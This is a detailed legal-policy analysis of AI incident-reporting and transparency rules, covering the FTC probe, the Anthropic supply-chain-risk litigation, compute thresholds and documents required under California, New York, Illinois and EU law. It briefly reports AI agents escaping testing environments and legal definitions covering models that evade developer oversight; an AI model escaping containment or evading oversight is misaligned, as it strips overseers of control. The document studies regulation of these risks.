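The FTC's founding statute allows it to order companies to file special reports and answer specific questions in writing. By early October, Stan reported, Ferguson had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. Formal demands were due within weeks. The commission has to issue such orders itself, for its own purposes under its statute, and a company can contest them in court. This power and section 705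 of the Defense Production Act are the closest things the administration has to a ready-made reporting mandate, but the October statement relied on neither.

### The designation of Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic, which began over contract terms, shows how far procurement leverage can go. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its services without the restrictions. The court observed that the company could hardly be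 both a threat to national security and essential to it.

When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth wrote on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department then designated the company under two statutes, a 2010 provision on defense purchasing (section 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that these are separate authorities that it had to challenge in separate courts.

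The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and the court held that openly insisting on contract terms was neither sabotage nor subversion. The court also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before acting. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

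On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training and that the department could not be expected to use old versions forever.

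The rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, because the 2018 act has a broader definition. But after reviewing largely the same events, the California court found that the government had retaliated for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The courts also disagreed about whether the department could act first and hear the company's objections later.

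On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Three reversals are a small sample, but they are a reason not to treat the September decision as settled law.

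If the decision stands, a developer that refused to accept a reporting clause could face the same treatment. The department would have to connect the refusal to a risk that someone would manipulate the product, which is harder than it was with Anthropic's limits on use. Exclusion also has limited reach. In the California case, government lawyers conceded that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A company that has already lost its government business also has less reason to report.

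### Challenging the October demand in court

If a developer did not report an incident and an agency tried to punish it for disobeying the October 9 statement, the developer would probably first cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In that case, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, holding that a president's power to issue such an order must come from a statute or the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson added that this power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the president defies Congress's will.

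The October statement names no authorizing statute. The developer could add that Congress chose a different procedure for a similar problem. Its 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies set a 72-hour reporting deadline and told CISA to define the covered companies and incidents by rule. The government's best reply is that the president may protect federal systems, and that Anthropic's model had used one. That justifies blocking the model and asking what happened, but it does not explain why a company must report damage to a private website. Still, the developer should not rely only on the argument that the government lacks authority, because the California court rejected Anthropic's separate claim that officials had exceeded their constitutional powers, though it ruled for the company on other grounds.

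A more practical argument is that the task force skipped the notice-and-comment rulemaking that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) usually requires before an agency can bind the public. Issuing the demand as a press statement does not avoid that requirement. The California court cited a 2003 case in which the D.C. Circuit treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding regulation.

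The government could answer that the task force merely stated a policy, which needs no comment period, but it would then be conceding that companies are free to ignore the policy. The government could instead invoke the APA's exceptions for military affairs and for emergencies. These might cover an urgent demand for reports of intrusions into defense networks, but they fit poorly with a permanent duty on every AI company, especially now that officials have had almost two months to publish a proposal.

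The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to limit climate rules for power plants. The October statement cites no statute, so the doctrine would matter mainly if the government later relied on one. Reporting alone may not be a major question. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would impose only a small burden, and the government could argue that a reporting requirement leaves companies free to build what they like. The demand that companies remedy "any and all harm" is far more vulnerable, because it has no limit on cost and would in effect create a new system of liability.

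*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) would also matter once the government named a statute. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but since that decision judges must determine the best reading themselves. If Commerce revived the 2023 reporting duty, a court would not have to accept the department's view that section 705 extends to the results of biological weapons tests. The government would point to the discretion that section 705 gives the president. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted, as long as the agency stays within the limits of that grant. This is a good argument for a properly issued survey, but it does not apply to a statement that was not issued under section 705.

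In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the court held that this does not include the power to tax them. The government has a stronger case for requiring reports than it had for tariffs, because the act expressly allows the president to require information about the transactions it covers. Those transactions must involve a foreign interest, even if the president declares an emergency over AI. The act could support reports on foreign customers who rent American computers, as Biden's order proposed, but not reports on an American company's accident on an American website.

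### Why companies may never bring the case

The October demand looks weak under each of these doctrines if the government treats it as binding. A company may still struggle to get a ruling, because the government can say the demand is not binding and wait.

Courts can generally review an agency's decision under the APA only if it is final, meaning the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. In Anthropic's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a social media post by Secretary Hegseth met this test. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant the post's ban on all business with Anthropic literally, since he had no authority to impose it. The court replied that if lack of authority made orders unreviewable, courts could never review unlawful ones. It noted that the secretary himself had issued the ban, that it took effect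 at once, and that his department could enforce it quietly by denying contracts to companies that disobeyed.

The October statement also came from senior officials and demanded immediate compliance. But Hegseth told contractors exactly what they could no longer do, while the task force left the reporting procedure for later and named no consequence. The task force also may not count as an agency. The APA does not cover the president, and courts have generally excluded White House bodies that only advise and assist him. A company might have to wait until the FTC or the Department of War acted on the statement and then sue that agency.

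A company must also show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The cost of preparing reports could be enough if the company faced a credible threat of enforcement. Outsiders would have a harder time showing standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states sued over federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them. An AI company's customers or investors would face the same difficulty if the company disclosed an incident and said it had done so voluntarily.

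Developers also have commercial reasons not to sue. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. When the company later asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the FASCSA designation, the judges refused. According to MeriTalk, they reasoned that the harm was "relatively contained" and affected a single company, while a pause would involve judges in military procurement during an active conflict. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the later ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A developer with government customers and export licenses to protect risks much less by filing an incident report than by challenging in court the White House's right to ask for it.

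## Which models and developers are covered

Thousands of companies build or adapt AI models, but governments want reports from only a few. Lawmakers have used four tests to select them: the computation used to train a model, the size of the company, what the model can do, and whether an authority has designated the model. Most measures combine at least two of these tests.

| Measure | Training compute | Company size | Capability | Designation |
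|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Strong performance at dangerous tasks | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | None | "High impact capabilities" | European Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million brings extra duties | None | None |
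| June 2026 executive order | None | None | Classified cyber benchmark | NSA director |

### Calculating training compute

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". New York and Illinois copied the definition. A developer can estimate this total before training starts with the approximation C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

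The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the parameter and token counts gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one.

Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach 10^26 FLOP. It could have trained the same model on 41 trillion tokens, trained a model with 1.07 trillion parameters on the same data, or increased both parameters and tokens by about 62%, to 658 billion and 25 trillion. It could also have continued training the finished model with another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

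Unlike BIS's 2024 proposal, the three state laws don't specify whether a multiplication and an addition carried out in a single step count as one operation or two. They count as two under the formula, so a developer that counted them as one could use twice as much compute before the law applied.

The lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, appeared only in the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). A model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of DNA or similar data. The state laws have no equivalent threshold. They would probably not cover a specialized biological model, however much compute it used, because their definition of a foundation model requires a broad data set, general output and a wide range of tasks.

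### Later training and modified models

Developers now do much of their work after the first training run, and SB 53 counts the computing power used in that work toward its threshold. The total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it later.

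California defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use," enough compute to meet the threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same wording. Because the definition includes "intends to use," it covers a developer from the start of a large training run, before the model exists. It is harder to determine whether the definition covers a company that modifies someone else's model.

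If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the model's total passes 10^26, but neither company has used that much compute itself. On the most natural reading, neither is a frontier developer in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the phrase "has used, or intends to use" and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A court could read that wording to include the first company's compute, which would make the second company a frontier developer in Illinois alone.

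In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, the AI Act's term for a developer, only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The modifier's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. If the original provider trains its own model further, by any amount, the guidelines treat the result as the same model.

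### Company size

Every frontier developer has some duties under the state laws, but a "large frontier developer" has more, including publishing a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so SpaceX's sales would count toward xAI's total because Elon Musk controls both. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little would not count as large.

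New York originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

SB 53 requires even frontier developers below the revenue line to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, although CSIS describes the law as covering only companies above that line. New York's civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes California's penalties the same way. A small developer that failed to report an incident would therefore break the law but would not face those fines.

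New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research. Gluck notes that California's law has neither provision. The territorial limit probably excludes few companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are available to users in the state.

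### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's legal test for systemic risk is based on capability, and training compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission judges with technical tools such as benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total "shall be presumed" to have them. The act's definition of systemic risk, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers significant effects on the EU market and negative effects on health, safety, security or fundamental rights that can spread widely through products built on the model.

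A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it safe enough to avoid the classification. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated, and the model then keeps its classification.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the first criteria the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the number of users, how easily the model scales and its access to tools, so a model trained with little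 compute could qualify if it has millions of users.

California considered a weaker version of this power but left it out of the final SB 53. According to CSIS, an earlier draft required the attorney general to alert the Legislature if smaller developers began to create catastrophic risks. The attorney general could have proposed a response, but extending the law to those developers would have taken new legislation.

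### The classified cyber benchmark

The June 2026 order defines covered models by capability alone. It told officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the published text, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. That phrase directly follows the passage on setting the threshold, so the order is clearer about who sets the threshold than about who applies it to a particular model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, read the phrase as giving the director both decisions. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and officials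 may share their assessments "as appropriate".

A classified test is much harder to plan for than a compute threshold. A company can work out its training compute months ahead, but it learns its test score only after someone has tested the model and chosen to share the result. Levi and colleagues advise developers to assess their models' cyber abilities themselves, arrange security clearances for staff who will deal with the government, and allow for the government's access period in their release schedules.

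The secret test should be more accurate on the danger it measures. It could cover a small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers and exclude a huge one that isn't. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. But testers will underrate a model if they give it poor instructions or too few tools, and outside researchers can't check a classified test for such errors. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

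These drawbacks matter less while the label leads only to a voluntary program. If Congress attached fines to the label, developers could fairly demand to know the threshold.

### How many models and companies qualify

Most public counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute. CSIS reports that as of May 2026 Epoch listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around 15 more above 10^25, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, for a total of about 18. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months. The EU also places lighter duties on general-purpose models starting at about 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports an Epoch count of at least 201 models at that level and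 another 126 that might reach it.

CSIS concludes that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because Epoch can list a model only if it has enough information to estimate the model's compute. None of the three models is from Google or Anthropic, whose Mythos model alarmed the White House in April 2026 with its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Outsiders probably lacked the figures to place the two companies' models above the threshold, though both companies may instead have reached the frontier with less compute than their rivals.

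Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each developer had two or three of the 30, they would come from 10 to 15 companies. As of December 2026, between five and 15 companies probably exceed the state compute threshold, and most of them probably also exceed the revenue threshold. Nobody outside the government can make a similar estimate for covered frontier models, because the threshold is classified and the order doesn't require officials to publish the names.

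### What a compute threshold misses

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. The state definitions count later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a student trained from scratch is not a modified version of the teacher, so the teacher's compute probably doesn't count.

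New York's legislators tried to close this gap. A version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS attributes this provision to concern over R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The final law dropped the provision, which CSIS thinks would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. R1 supports that point. CSIS calls it a distilled model, but DeepSeek made it mainly through reinforcement learning on an earlier model, then distilled smaller models from it.

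R1 also shows how far better methods can reduce the compute a capable model needs. DeepSeek reported that the earlier model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. If efficiency gains halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take less than the EU threshold within four years.

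The threshold also leaves out computation at run time, when a model works through a problem before answering. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token the model produces. If the 405-billion-parameter model wrote 10 million tokens while working on a hard problem, it would use about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. The extra reasoning could still make it much more capable. The threshold does count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way.

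Regulators also depend on developers to report their own totals. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models describe two ways to estimate compute, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware used to train it. The 6ND formula is an example of the first. For the second, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach and the training time. Sixteen thousand chips that could each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An agency with purchase records or cloud bills could use this method to check a developer's figure. The 2023 order would have given officials some of that evidence by making cluster owners report their machines, but the state laws do not require this.

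Defenders reply that compute is known before training ends and is easy to measure, while a capability test needs a finished model and skilled testers. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether the EU's compute criterion covers them. The defenders are right that a rule needs a simple way to decide who must report first, and no other measure does this as well. But a compute threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. In the EU, the Commission can already cover such a model by designating it, if the Commission learns of it in time.

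### Who can change the thresholds

Whoever revises the threshold has to decide what it is for. Raising it keeps the law focused on the newest models but exempts older ones that are as dangerous as before. Leaving it unchanged brings in more models each year as computing gets cheaper, including many far behind the frontier. Lowering it would cover efficient models such as R1, along with many harmless ones.

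The European Commission has the strongest power to revise a compute threshold. Article 51 requires it to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

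California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend that the Legislature change them. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two criteria are reasons to keep a compute threshold, and the third is a reason to add some way to check it.

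New York's new AI office can use its annual reports to recommend changes from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency can do the same from 2029. Gluck contrasts New York's power to make rules with California's reliance on recommendations, but New York's statute authorizes rules to "implement" the law and add reporting requirements, and doesn't mention changing the definitions. A company could challenge a rule that replaced 10^26 with another number, because the legislature wrote 10^26 into the statute.

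At the federal level, the 2023 order required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. BIS kept the 10^26 threshold in its 2024 proposal, and the process ended when the order was revoked. The June 2026 order is the most flexible. It requires officials to "maintain" the classified benchmark, and the NSA director can change the threshold without a vote, a comment period or a public announcement.

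## What developers must publish and file

California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers of the largest models to publish or file documents even when nothing has gone wrong. California's requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's requirements and the first of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's have covered new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, though the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

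### California's three documents

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework. They include how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

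SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A framework therefore doesn't have to cover job losses, discrimination, or many small harms that add up to a large one.

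The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore not learn that a company has relaxed a safeguard until several weeks later.

The second document is a transparency report, due by the day a company releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

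A "substantially modified" version of an old model also needs a report. But the law leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a company that sets a high threshold could release many updates without a new report.

Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its employees use. The third document covers part of that gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the developer's framework must also cover internally used models, including the risk that they get around the company's oversight. The summary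 depends on what the company has chosen to assess, so if its framework requires only a brief annual check, Cal OES will receive little in most quarters.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a confidential portal for these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. In the published documents, a company may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to send that text to any agency.

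### What New York adds

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same three documents and copies California's ten framework topics. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording gives its attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. New York also requires a company to get the agreement of the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services to file its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California the company only has to notify Cal OES.

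New York also requires an ownership disclosure. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so it may have no owners to list.

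The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported facts change. The AI office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Filing works like a business registration, in that the statute gives the office no express power to reject a company that has filed a complete statement and paid its share of the office's costs.

The office may by rule also require developers to report what happened after a critical safety incident and to send their frameworks directly to the office.

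### The Illinois audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It requires the same three documents as California and the same ownership disclosure as New York, which companies must renew every year in Illinois. Its main addition is an annual independent audit. Illinois is the first state to require one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

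California also considered requiring audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier, on January 1, 2028, along with its framework requirements. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

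The Illinois General Assembly did not create a license for auditors, but it requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's results. This arrangement still has a familiar weakness of financial auditing, because the auditor has a reason to please a developer that will choose an auditor again the next year.

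The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the act, which requires it to publish a framework, follow it, report on new models and summarize internal risks. The auditor must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. But Section 10 doesn't set a safety standard for models. A company that followed its framework could release a dangerous model if the framework allowed it, and the auditor could still report full compliance. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported incidents on time.

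Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These limits protect secrets, but they would make it harder for an auditor to check a complicated test result or to defend a finding that the company disputes.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act is less clear about whether officials can see the full report. It gives them access on request "with redactions", but its public records exemption covers unredacted reports they hold, which suggests that legislators expected them to have some. The act requires a company to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for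 finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

### The EU's documents

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider's first EU duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the conditions for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet them. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice will usually be due before training or early in it. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets.

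The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to prepare technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents, which vary with the model's size and risk. The provider keeps this documentation up to date and sends it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority only on request. It must also publish a summary of the training data and give more limited documentation to companies that build products on the model.

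For systemic-risk models, the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies two more documents. One is a "state-of-the-art" framework that signatories must adopt, which is a higher standard than any of the state laws sets. The framework must divide each major risk into tiers, justify the level of risk the company considers acceptable, and outline the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies therefore have to choose their limits in advance, when they have less reason to loosen them for a product that is ready to sell.

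In the Model Report, the company applies the framework to one model. It must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, describe its safeguards and their limitations, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that. It must also report developments that could affect risk management more widely, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

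The AI Office receives the full framework and a Model Report redacted only where national security law requires, so it sees much more than any of the three states does. The public may see less, because the Code requires developers to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, although AI Frontiers describes publication as mandatory.

| Document | Regime | When due | Recipient | Status |
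|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Once the company is a large frontier developer (Illinois from 2028); material changes within 30 days | Company website | Public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | By release | Company website | Public, with redactions |
| Internal-use risk summary | California, New York, Illinois | Every three months or on another schedule | Cal OES; New York AI office; Illinois emergency agency | Confidential |
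| Ownership disclosure | New York, Illinois | Before work on a frontier model in the state; renewed every two years (New York) or one (Illinois) | New York AI office; Illinois emergency agency | State publishes list of filers |
| Audit report | Illinois | 30 days after the company receives it | Company website; emergency agency; attorney general | Public, with redactions |
| Threshold notice | EU AI Act | Two weeks after the company knows | European Commission | Commission publishes list of models |
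| Technical documentation | EU AI Act | Kept up to date | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Confidential |
| Training data summary | EU AI Act | By release | Public | Public |
| Framework | EU Code | Confirmed within four weeks of the notice and two weeks before release; sent five business days later | AI Office | Full text to the office; public summary if needed |
| Model Report | EU Code | By release, then updated | AI Office | Full text to the office; public summary if needed |

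### One model's calendar

Suppose a private software company with $2 billion in annual revenue decides to build its first frontier model in 2028, when all four regimes will apply if nobody amends them. It has engineers in New York and Chicago, plans to sell in Europe and has signed the Code. On September 4, 2028, it settles on a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training starts on October 2 and runs for 100 days at 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The model passes the EU threshold after five days and the state threshold after 50, but neither date starts a deadline, because the company planned from the start to pass both. Employees start using the model on January 16, 2029, the same day the company completes an assessment of the risks of internal use. The company releases the model on March 5.

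| Date | What the company owes | Authority or law |
|---|---|---|
| September 18, 2028 | Notice that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |
| October 2, 2028 | Published safety framework | California, New York and Illinois laws |
| October 2, 2028 | Ownership disclosures | New York AI office; Illinois emergency agency |
| October 16, 2028 | Final version of the framework under the Code | EU Code |
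| October 23, 2028 | Full text of that framework | AI Office |
| December 31, 2028 | Start of the duty to hire an auditor every year | Illinois law |
| March 5, 2029 | Transparency report with risk summaries | California, New York and Illinois laws |
| March 5, 2029 | Model Report and public training data summary | AI Office; EU AI Act |
| April 16, 2029 | Summary of internal-use risks | Cal OES; New York AI office; Illinois emergency agency |
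| September 5, 2029 | Updated Model Report | AI Office |
| October 2, 2029 | Yearly framework review; renewed Illinois disclosure | State laws; Illinois emergency agency |

The state framework date is a cautious reading, since the statutes give a new large developer no grace period. Some EU dates are flexible. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can file an interim Model Report at release and the full report by March 26, 15 business days later. It can skip the September update if, for example, the model's abilities and behavior haven't changed or the company is about to release a more capable model.

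The Commission would learn of this model 24 weeks before its release. The states would know that the company was a frontier developer, but under the default schedule they would receive the first summary of internal risks six weeks after the model went on sale. Quarterly reports are too slow to warn officials about a model that moves quickly from training to release, but they are more useful for models a company keeps for its own use.

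### What companies have written so far

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all 12 would have scored 52%. Another group might choose different criteria, but the low scores matter because SB 53 made such frameworks mandatory without setting a minimum for their content.

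Outsiders cannot judge the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents starting in 2027, but SB 53 does not require even anonymized information about the summaries. New York and Illinois allow their agencies to include other relevant safety information in their annual reports, which could include information about the summaries.

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that the framework required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, before releasing such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require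 those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It said its tests had found no such ability and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

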